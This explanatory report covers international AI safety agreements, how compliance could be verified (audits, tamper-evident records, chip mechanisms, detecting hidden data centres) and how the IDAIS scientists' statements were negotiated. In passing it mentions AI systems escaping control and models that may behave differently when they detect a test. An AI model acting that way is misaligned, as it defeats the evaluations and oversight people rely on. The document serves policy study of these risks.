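Governments have mostly supported more investment in AI safety research without adopting the one-third target. The action plan released at China's World AI Conference in July 2025 includes more R&D investment in interpretability, transparency and safety, but Concordia AI found no clear arrangements for carrying it out. In May 2026, Singapore held its second international scientific meeting on AI safety to drive public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities.

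The Singapore AI Safety Institute expected AI investment that year to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, or more than $400 billion. Much of that pays for buildings and chips rather than research, so one third of it would be the wrong target for safety spending. But 1 per cent would still be over $4 billion a year, more than the company in the example would have to add to its research budget for safety to reach one third.

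## Checking compliance between states

A country that makes its AI companies wait for a safety case, or move a third of their research money to safety, slows them down. If its rivals don't do the same, it loses ground and is still exposed to the danger, since a system that escapes control abroad can cause damage at home. Governments therefore want to know whether others are complying. Inspecting one another's data centres is the obvious way to check, but these hold model weights, customers' data and sometimes military work. A rival could use even a count of the chips to judge a country's strength, and an address to target an attack.

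*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford institute that published the report, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

It is also much easier to show that something happened than that nothing else did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the task into four claims that an inspector has to check:

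1. The country trained and ran its declared models in the way it says.
2. These models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so even perfect tests of the models it declares are of little use if nobody looks for hidden ones.

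### From watching data centres to an international body

The Oxford signers wanted governments to monitor large data centres, but listed this under domestic regulation (IDAIS). When an American agency monitors training runs at data centres in Virginia, China learns nothing from this unless the agency shares what it finds. Still, a government can't make reliable declarations to other states if it doesn't know what is happening in its own data centres.

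The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a check by companies that rent out chips. Before renting a developer enough chips to train a highly capable model, the company confirms that the developer has notified a government or an international body. This could work for developers that rent their computing power, but it is less effective for companies that own their chips. A developer can also avoid the check by renting in a country that doesn't take part.

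The Beijing signers also proposed an international audit to determine whether each country's AI rules meet a global standard. Access to global markets would depend on the result (IDAIS).

In Venice, the signers proposed that the international body that would coordinate emergency plans could eventually also set standards for verification methods and commit to using them to enforce each country's rules on safety cases. The signers wanted states to check developers' claims first, such as test results and whether the safeguards in a safety case exist. Later, states might check one another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs" (IDAIS). Global funds would pay for research on verification methods that protect secrets. Noema printed a version of the text in which these funds eventually reach a third of AI research and development, instead of "a significant fraction", so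 the signers may have weakened the figure in a late draft.

Inspectors checking the behavioural red lines proposed in Shanghai would need records of what AI systems do in use as well as how developers trained them. For a service that handles a million tasks a day, this would mean collecting far more data, much of it private. IDAIS's summary of the statement includes an international body to coordinate these checks but no method for collecting the data.

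### Market access as a penalty

The United States already applies something like the Beijing proposal to airlines. If a country's aviation authority doesn't meet international safety standards, its airlines can't add new services to American airports. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could lose its foreign customers if its home country's rules failed an audit.

The signers thought this would "effectively" prevent anyone from developing systems that breach the red lines. That is too optimistic. An audit of regulations shows what a country requires on paper, and a secret laboratory can ignore good rules as easily as bad ones. The threat also matters only to those who need foreign customers. Let G be a state's gain from an undetected violation, P its loss if others catch it, and q the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if

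(1 − q) × G > q × P

so to deter it, q has to be above G / (G + P). If the gain is worth 10 and the loss 40, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough. For a country with a large home market, exclusion might cost only 5, and the chance of detection would then have to exceed 67 per cent. A military laboratory that sells nothing would hardly notice the penalty. Market access is therefore a reasonable way to bring smaller exporting countries into an agreement, but a weak way to hold the United States or China to one.

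The penalty also harms the countries that impose it, because their hospitals and companies lose a useful product. And a state could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University, argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have already become tools of industrial policy that protect selected American firms and control access to markets. An international audit would be less open to this abuse than a national one, provided that China and the United States both helped write the standard. The Venice signers kept market access only as an example of a possible incentive or penalty.

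### Audits, software records and chips

The Venice statement names three kinds of verification: third-party audits, software audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. For example, country A might declare that its new model failed to complete an agreed hacking test, which is the result everyone hoped for, and country B might want to verify this.

**Audits.** Inspectors from B, or from an organisation that both countries accept, interview the staff, read the records and repeat the test. They can establish how the model they are given performs and whether the employees' accounts agree. This method exposes the most sensitive information, since developers may have to hand over the model itself. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that without access to the model, outsiders can't be confident that the result came from the right model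 or that the developer hasn't changed it since. An audit can also fail because the company presents a weaker model or the staff have rehearsed their answers. A may suspect, perhaps correctly, that some of the inspectors are spies.

**Software audit trails.** State A's computers record each step of training and testing, and calculate a fingerprint of each record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. Each new record includes the previous fingerprint, so removing a record from the middle leaves a detectable gap. A sends State B only the fingerprints, which reveal almost nothing. If B later doubts a step, A shows the record, and B recalculates the fingerprint to confirm that the record is the original. This proves that A hasn't changed the record since sending the fingerprint, but not that the record was true to begin with or that A recorded everything.

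Harack and colleagues combine such fingerprints with a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together. A brings its model there in encrypted form. The centre checks the fingerprint, runs B's secret test on the model and releases only the result, so B never sees the model and A never sees the test. This would remove much of the tradeoff between transparency and security, but both sides would have to trust every machine in the building. A would also want some assurance that B's test measures hacking ability and doesn't leak information about the model.

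**Mechanisms on chips.** A chip can log the programs it runs and sign the log with a secret key, so that B can tell which chip produced it. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to leave the smallest margin of error of all these methods. If they work, B learns only that A followed the rules, but a back door in the chip might let its maker learn everything. China would have good reason to worry about back doors in American designs, and the United States about back doors in Chinese ones. Harack and colleagues explain that inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. A also has the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers can spend years trying to tamper with them.

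The RAND and Oxford groups both see devices outside the chip, such as taps on network cables and tamper-proof power meters, as an alternative. These don't need the most advanced technology, so rival countries could make them together in older factories and attach them to chips already in use.

### A declared training run

Suppose A and B agree that neither will carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the other's consent. A declares a run on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can carry out 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of this because it spends part of the time waiting for data. The run takes

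10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

An inspector who has counted the chips doesn't have to trust the 40 per cent figure, because even at full speed the chips would need 116 days to reach the limit and couldn't have reached it in 90. But an H100 carries out about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, which cuts the 116 days to 58. The inspector therefore also needs to know the number format to be sure the chips stayed under the limit.

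| Evidence | What the inspector can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most the site could have computed | How much it did compute |
| Power meter, showing about 10 megawatts | When the chips were busy | Whether they trained a model or served customers |
| Meter on the network between chips | Whether the chips worked together in the way training requires | The data and the purpose |
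| Fingerprints and repeated samples of the training | Whether the company trained the model it declared | The model's abilities, unless someone tests it |

To take such samples, the inspector has the company save the unfinished model 1,000 times and hand over a fingerprint of each version. The inspector then picks 30 intervals at random. For each one, a trusted group of chips repeats the training from the saved version to see whether it arrives at the next. This is 3 per cent of the work, so 300 chips can do it in 90 days. If the company falsified a tenth of the intervals, the chance that all 30 samples miss the fraud is

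0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

If it falsified only one interval in a hundred, the chance would be 74 per cent. Rounding can also make an honest repetition differ slightly from the original, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit.

Small amounts of extra work are hard to exclude as well. If the chips ran at 45 per cent of their top speed and the inspector accepts a figure of 40 per cent, the company has 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP unaccounted for. That is about 1,600 times the compute it took to strip the safeguards from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips over several months.

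The company could also move the unfinished model to another site after 90 days and continue training it there. Using four sites in succession would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without any site exceeding the limit. Inspectors would have to follow the model from site to site instead of treating each data centre separately.

### Data centres that nobody declares

This example is close to the smallest size that outsiders can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips. At this size, the building needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small site. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

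The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open-source study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But no one in the study was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

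Sales records can also help identify who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters like the one in the example. An inspector who knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI had located the data centres of only 15 per cent of them.

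A lower compute limit would in principle cover more of the dangerous models, but it is harder to enforce because a small hidden site can exceed it sooner. Published proposals for an international limit range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A single container with 100 chips could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 290 days, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes almost eight years with 1,000 chips. But if algorithms improve as fast as the *Science* paper assumed, in three years 1,000 chips will need only about six months to achieve the same result as that eight-year run.

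People may notice activity that satellites miss, and Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. If each of 200 employees at a secret site independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. With 20 employees, it is 18 per cent. These three layers need little new technology, but their success depends on how loyal the staff are, and a state that punishes informants severely could reduce each employee's chance of reporting to almost zero.

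### The comparison with nuclear arms control

The Beijing signers invoked the Cold War, and the Venice signers later wrote that trusted verification had once allowed rival states to make agreements and could do so again. Noema compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 onwards and helped prepare several arms control treaties.

The comparison with nuclear arms control holds best for the politics. Dong argues that states should cooperate first and rebuild trust later, the reverse of the usual advice. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other, so they relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections. Better verification methods also made new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became realistic only after the two sides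 found new ways to check each other's missiles. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what came out of the gate.

Advanced chips have a similar bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest structures. New chips are therefore much easier to track than the millions already sold, just as a few large uranium enrichment plants are easier to monitor than every laboratory that handles uranium.

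But missiles have one purpose, and inspectors can count them and watch workers cut them up. The chips used to train a dangerous model can also run translation software, so counting them as they leave the factory doesn't show how they will be used. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run produces no signal abroad. Developers can also copy a finished model in minutes, so destroying one copy may leave others in use. Dong adds that, unlike warheads, models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. An inspection's findings can therefore be out of date within weeks.

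In these respects AI is closer to biology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. This supports the Venice signers' demand for verification, but it also shows that states may sign a treaty that lacks it.

The 1987 treaty also shows the limits of detection. The United States accused Russia of violating it, Russia denied this, and the treaty ended in 2019. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can only report a suspected violation to governments and the UN Security Council, which decide what to do. An international body for AI would have the same limits unless its members gave it the power to act on violations itself.

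### How ready the methods are

In 2025, Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years. For systems that detect and respond to AI emergencies, the ratings were "no" immediately and "maybe" after five years, although the Venice signers had put emergency agreements first. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

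These ratings allow for pessimistic assumptions, such as developers being able to split training between many small data centres. But they also assume political will, and five years is a long time given that the London signers expected new hacking dangers within one year.

Harack and colleagues say that devices outside the chip might take only months of concentrated work to design, build and install, whereas new mechanisms on chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Baker and colleagues warn that states could get around both until engineers solve a long list of problems. For example, nobody has yet shown how to confirm from network traffic alone that a cluster ran only the declared work. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about whether and how soon hardware that could convince rival states can be built.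 The most optimistic expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

The papers' agreement on the main options is weaker evidence than if independent groups had reached it, because the field is small and their contributors overlap. Baker, Harack, Trager and Stuart Russell all took part in the discussion behind the UN brief, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and the Oxford papers.

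Later work hasn't changed the picture much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon they could work. Most of the nearly ready ones help a government monitor chips or enforce its own rules. The ones a treaty needs most, such as meters on chips, proof of what a training run involved and remote off-switches, are still in research and development. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that could be in place within about a year. These would cover where exported American chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the checks could later help to monitor international agreements. But the checks let the seller monitor the buyer, and China would hardly accept a treaty in which only Chinese data centres were open to inspection.

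Researchers have meanwhile chosen rules that are easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer to ban dangerous development directly, but consider this impossible while people understand the dangers so poorly. They focus instead on checking that chips aren't being used for large training runs. The size of a run is a crude measure of danger, since a large run can be harmless and a small one dangerous, but inspectors can measure it.

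In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Verification is one such tool, because a company or country can risk slowing down only if it can see that its competitors are slowing down too. The simplest form of pacing, and the easiest to check, would be a partial shutdown. If two parties agree to switch off half their chips for three months, a power meter on each cluster is enough to confirm that they have done so, and it reveals nothing about the models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat such a shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubts. Its drawback is that the idle chips can't do harmless work either. More precise methods would let hospitals and banks keep their AI services while large training runs stopped.

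### A Chinese case for verifiable safety

Dong published a Chinese argument for such methods in August 2026, a month after Xi Jinping had linked AI to "common security" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around the closed models of American companies as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese promise of safety without outside checks. Dong wants both countries to rely on tests that third parties can repeat, on records that reveal any tampering, and on mathematical proofs about code.

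The essay is more optimistic than the technical papers about what cryptography can do. Dong writes that it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of narrow claims, such as that a record hasn't changed, but proving claims about a whole training run is still a research problem.

Dong accepts that verification can't remove politics from AI, since governments will still argue about where to draw red lines and whose test data to use. Verification would also have to be continuous and jointly designed, on the assumption that states will try to evade it. The Venice signers had similarly asked for international teams to develop the methods and try to break them. A power meter whose readings American and Chinese engineers had both tried and failed to falsify would be more convincing than one built by either side alone, and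 the engineers could begin work on it before their governments agreed on any limit.

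## How Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the wording

At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, scientists from Chinese and American institutions signed a statement demanding international audits of their own countries' AI rules, with access to foreign markets at stake. When officials of the two governments met in Switzerland two months later, the Chinese side turned the conversation to American export controls. Agreement was easier for the scientists because they spoke only for themselves and the organisers had chosen both the participants and the subject. But these advantages don't fully explain how they agreed on measures as specific as registering training runs.

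### From invitation to signature

The four convenors of the first meeting, near Oxford, invited scientists and governance experts to three days of closed discussion. IDAIS hasn't published the invitation criteria or the names of people who declined.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that scientists presented their research plans and discussed possible forms of regulation on the first day, and had a consensus statement by the end of it. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI.

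Somebody almost certainly brought a draft, because one day is very little time for 24 signers to write 640 words from scratch. If each of them spoke for just ten minutes, that would take four hours. The public accounts don't identify who wrote the draft.

In Venice, the first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to IDAIS. All four reappear in the statement, so whoever set the agenda had already influenced its outline. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants spent the first half of the event on the text and then presented it to policy experts. In Shanghai, too, the participants held technical and governance discussions first and met Chinese officials and executives afterwards. In London in 2026, the participants drafted and signed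 their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University.

Publication usually took longer. The Oxford statement came out eleven days after the meeting. FAR.AI announced the Beijing statement after six days and the Venice statement after seven. A Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets also places the Beijing release in the days after the meeting. The higher funding figure in Noema's version of the Venice statement suggests that the signers could have changed some words in the meantime.

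IDAIS has released no minutes, drafts or rejected proposals, so nobody outside the meetings knows who objected to what, or whether the group deleted disputed sentences, softened them, or kept them and lost signatures. Of the more than 20 experts in Oxford, 19 signed. The others' reasons are unknown and could range from a serious objection to an employer's rule against signing statements.

### Who signed

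The counts below come from the signer lists IDAIS published. They use each person's first listed post, and a person can appear in more than one row.

| | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Had signed an earlier IDAIS statement | – | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Institutions in mainland China | 4 (21%) | 13 (54%) | 11 (35%) | 15 (47%) |
| Companies | 0 | 4 (17%) | 2 (6%) | 3 (9%) |
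| Government bodies, international or standards organisations, think tanks | 2 (11%) | 1 (4%) | 5 (16%) | 2 (6%) |
| Staff of the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The four lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people.

| Statements signed | People | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 6 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Fynn Heide (Safe AI Forum) |
| Three | 8 | Hinton, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang HongJiang, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Robert Trager, Chen Xin |
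| Two | 14 | Include Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Sam Bowman and Tian Tian |
| One | 30 | Include Ed Felten, Toby Ord, Mary Robinson and Dan Hendrycks |

Some of these numbers are slightly uncertain. ITU lists the same 19 names for Oxford. A separate IDAIS directory of signers confirms every name for Beijing and Venice, but adds Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song to the Venice list and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum to the Oxford and Beijing lists. If the directory is right, seven people signed all four statements. The Shanghai list is harder to confirm because only a few of its 32 names, including the best-known ones, also appear as signers in other accounts.

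Two thirds of the Shanghai signers had signed an earlier statement, but just over half of the 58 people on the lists signed only once. Many of the Chinese signers changed with the host. The Beijing Academy of AI, which hosted the second meeting, had three people on the Beijing list and none on the Shanghai list. In Shanghai, five of the 15 signers from mainland China belonged to the two local hosts, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory. A person's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, since they may not have been invited.

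The signers are mainly professors, and few work at companies, especially Western ones. Bowman, of Anthropic, is the only signer whose first listed post is at a leading Western AI developer. No signer lists OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer. The lists include people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun, which all develop large models, but nobody from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

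### Signing from a distance

Some people signed without travelling to the meetings. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part in the Venice discussions remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Bengio joined the Shanghai meeting by video link and signed its statement, according to 古's report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025). Hinton's part in Venice is less clear. He is on the list of signers and FAR.AI names him among the participants, but IDAIS and Tsinghua AIR don't mention him in their accounts. Nobody is confirmed to have signed without taking part at all.

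Three signatories also arrived in Venice only for the second day, when the scientists had largely finished the statement: Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs a European committee on AI standards. They may have asked for changes, but their signatures are better evidence that the text persuaded outsiders than that they helped negotiate it.

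Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, attended but is not on the list of signers.

### The standing of the Chinese signers

The six Chinese signers with three or four signatures are all senior, and several have links to the state.

Andrew Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China. He taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, and he now runs two of its schools and the institute that co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. In March 2026, Heide led a delegation from the Safe AI Forum to Yao's College of AI for a safety seminar, so contact continues between the dialogues.

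Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang HongJiang both worked for Microsoft in Beijing before they became prominent in Chinese AI. Ya-Qin Zhang later ran Baidu, and Zhang HongJiang became the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. They know the companies that the proposed rules would affect, but neither has his main job at one of them.

Xue Lan, who holds posts at Tsinghua, chairs the expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up in 2019. He also coauthored the *Science* paper, so he agreed to similar demands in two different groups. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, leads Tsinghua's centre for international security and strategy, though she appears in the IDAIS lists without a title. She knows better than any computer scientist in the group which sentences Chinese diplomats would reject.

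Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, served on the United Nations advisory body on AI. The campaign site AI Red Lines also lists him as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His long-term aim differs from that of many Western signers. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of slides on his later work, presents risk prevention as the passive half of the task and a well-designed symbiosis between people and AI as the active half. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A colleague who thinks this symbiosis is unrealistic could still sign the same list of prohibitions, because the list doesn't cover what should come afterwards.

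None of this makes them representatives of the Chinese government. Press reports on the Beijing meeting took the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of tacit approval. A group of famous foreigners could hardly have met in Beijing to discuss a sensitive technology, with a state-funded institute as co-host, if the authorities had objected. The officials' presence shows that the government allowed the meeting and wanted to hear the result, but not that anyone in the government had accepted an international audit of Chinese regulations. The officials came after the scientists had agreed on their text, the organisers didn't name them or their ministries, and the only reaction on record is that they were enthusiastic.

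Two of the Shanghai signatures may be better evidence of official attitudes. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Employees there take a greater risk than a university professor does if they sign something the ministry dislikes. Wei and Hu probably knew that the ministry wouldn't object to the Shanghai text, but that doesn't mean they knew it would adopt the text.

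### A handbook for safety dialogues

On 31 October 2023, the day the Oxford statement came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide with advice for organisers who want to bring American and Chinese experts together. Heide helped to organise IDAIS, so the guide is a good source on how one IDAIS organiser thought about such meetings, but it is not an independent assessment. Guest, Aird and Heide also admitted that they had limited experience of safety dialogues.

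They had in mind track II diplomacy, which means talks on matters of state between people who do not officially represent their governments. Participants may know ministers well, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Guest and colleagues drew on handbooks for such talks and on three earlier examples: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of East-West workshops on AI ethics.

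Much of their advice is about keeping a conversation from turning into a negotiation. Organisers should put technical questions on the agenda, since these more often have a right answer that people can look for together. They should keep military uses of AI out of the discussion, because people tend to think one side's gain in national security is the other's loss. Participants shouldn't reveal who said what. If the whole group gets stuck, the organisers can split it into smaller ones to look for a position everyone can share. Translators and a common glossary also help.

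Guest and colleagues also wanted participants to understand how little influence some of the others have over their employers. Otherwise, trust suffers when an employer does something its employee argued against. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two years after Bowman signed in Venice, and anyone there who had thought he was signing for the company would have felt cheated.

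IDAIS has followed some of this advice by including people from third countries such as Singapore and Canada, which makes a meeting look less like a contest between two powers. Guest and colleagues also suggested meeting in fairly neutral places, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but the first four dialogues alternated between Europe and China.

### The Pugwash precedent

Noema traces this kind of meeting back to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which eleven intellectuals, most of them prominent scientists, warned of nuclear war and called for a conference of scientists. None of the eleven worked in the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists attended the conference when it met two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash. IDAIS had both Chinese and Western participants before it had a text, so its first statement could count as a joint one.

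The organisers of Pugwash believed that scientists could set aside their national loyalties when talking as scientists. Guest and colleagues report that historians have found this to be partly a myth, but a useful one, because it gave people a reason to stay on good terms when their governments weren't. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same imbalance with China. It could limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret their words. Listeners will wonder whether a Chinese professor who supports a treaty is passing on a government message, while an American who says the same thing may be expressing a private opinion.

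The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because so much of their money came from their early sponsor, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had a reputation for sympathy with communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance because it feared opponents would accuse it of listening to communist stooges. Other groups avoided Pugwash because they thought it too anti-communist. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from AI companies, which protects it against a similar charge about its funding. That policy can't do much about the suspicion that a text signed in Beijing serves the Chinese government, or that one containing American ideas about AI safety serves American companies.

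The comparison fails in one important respect, because private companies build most frontier models and few of their employees have signed the statements. In the 1950s, governments owned the bombs and employed most of the people who built them, so a scientist who convinced the right official had reached the people in charge.

### The English and Chinese texts

Two sides can reach agreement by each signing a different text. The Venice statement is the best one to check for this because Tsinghua AIR printed the English original and the official Chinese translation on the same page. Those labels suggest that the participants agreed on the text in English. The table shows the passages where the two versions differ most, with the Chinese translated literally back into English.

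| English | Chinese, translated literally | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts believe advanced AI "will arrive imminently" | Many think it will arrive "sooner" | Less urgent |
| "Tripwires" | "Early-warning trigger points", later "early-warning mechanism" | A tripwire sets off a fixed response, while a warning may only raise the alarm |
| A safety case "prior to deploying" models above a threshold | A highly credible safety argument "when" a model is above a threshold | No deadline in this sentence |
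| Automated checks "should" provide further assurance | They "can" provide it | A demand becomes an option |
| States can have checking methods "mutually enforced" | States can "supervise each other's implementation" of them | Somewhat weaker |
| An international "governance regime" to prevent dangerous models | An international "regulatory mechanism" | Somewhat stricter |

Most of these changes make the Chinese text milder, which could be deliberate, but carelessness is at least as likely. The translator used three different expressions for "safety case", one of which means "safety report", and translated "responsible scaling policies" as an awkward phrase about responsible expansion that few Chinese readers will understand. The missing deadline does appear later in the Chinese text, which requires outside auditors to do their work before a model is released.

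The most intrusive demands, such as proof of safety, access for auditors and checks between states, are the same in the Chinese and English versions. The agreement in Venice therefore didn't depend on telling each side something different.

The Oxford statement exists in at least two Chinese versions. The opening sentence describes risks as "unacceptable" in English and in the Chinese version on the IDAIS site, but as "intolerable" in Tsinghua University's version. This difference suggests that the participants did not negotiate the Chinese wording line by line. The Tsinghua version also calls AI safety a global "common interest", a looser expression than the economic term the Venice translator used a year later.

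A difference in the London text could matter more in practice. The text warns of attacks by non-state actors. On Tsinghua University's page, the English footnote defines these as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as people who act without a government's authorisation. If a criminal gang attacked a foreign power station under a secret contract with a government, the English definition would cover the gang but the Chinese one would not. Two governments that accepted the statement could therefore disagree about whether they had promised to cooperate against such a group.

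### Why they could be so specific

Guest and colleagues advised organisers to invite people who were keen to work with others on AI safety. A group chosen this way will easily agree that the danger is serious, but it will agree less easily on remedies, because someone can fear catastrophe and still think licences will only protect large companies. Zeng signed the Beijing red lines and then criticised the list for its lack of theory. The choice of participants therefore probably explains the warnings in the preambles better than the measures that follow.

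The measures may owe more to earlier work. In their guide, Guest and colleagues listed proposals that a dialogue could discuss, including licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, tracking of computing clusters, and better monitoring of incidents. They took most of these from papers by leading researchers on AI governance. Several of the Oxford signers' demands, such as monitoring large data centres, closely match this list. The participants could have chosen and adapted existing proposals instead of inventing new ones, which would explain how they became specific so quickly. The Chinese participants may also have mostly accepted an agenda that others had written, but only the unpublished drafts could show whether they did.

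A shared technical language helped. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang HongJiang had all worked for years in American universities or companies, and researchers in both China and the West read the same papers in English. A term like "training run" means much the same thing to both groups. Newer safety terms are less settled, and "safety case" has three translations. When a term has no fixed translation, people can agree to it before they notice that they understand it differently.

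The scientists took part unofficially, so they had to defend proposals such as international audits only to colleagues, while diplomats would have had to defend them to ministries that would lose power. This explains much of the boldness of the statements, and it is also why they are not binding. It probably helped the Western participants more, since Chinese participants have to consider how their government will react even when they speak for themselves.

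Open-ended wording also helped the scientists agree, most obviously the word "unduly" in the red line on power seeking. The Beijing signers left their list of red lines open to additions, so a participant who wanted another prohibition could sign without giving it up. In Venice six months later, the participants referred to the Beijing list and did not change it.

The Venice text is also vague in a subtler way, because its verbs are definite about what each country does at home and more hesitant about states checking one another. Developers "must" demonstrate safety to their own government, and states "should" require regular tests. But the international body "could" set standards for verification "over time", states "may" check one another's claims "in the future", and comprehensive verification comes "eventually". The participants put off the parts that touch on sovereignty. This looks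 like a compromise, but it is also a sensible order of work, because the methods for checking other states weren't ready.

The Beijing and Venice statements both leave out export controls and military AI, the subjects on which the two governments disagree most. Guest and colleagues had recommended avoiding military AI. One sentence in the Beijing text published by IDAIS comes close to the dispute over chips. In it, the signers want to prevent the spread of "the most dangerous technologies" while "ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI". An American official could read the first half as support for export controls, and a Chinese official could read the second half as criticism of them.

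Leaving out chip sales and armies helped the scientists agree, but it makes the agreement harder to apply. The Venice signers name mechanisms on AI chips as a method of verification, and China and the United States can hardly discuss those chips without discussing who may buy them. It is also unclear whether a ban on dangerous systems applies to armies if it doesn't mention them.

**A global public good.** The Venice signers' term for AI safety appeals to rivals because they can share the cost. Suppose a research programme costs 10 and brings each of two countries a benefit of 6. Neither will pay for it alone, since

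6 − 10 = −4

but if they share the cost, each gains

6 − 5 = 1

Both sides benefit from cooperation, even if they are rivals in everything else. This idea gives people a respectable reason to work with the other side and suits Chinese diplomacy, which often describes what China offers the world as a public good. It also fits the call for joint research funds.

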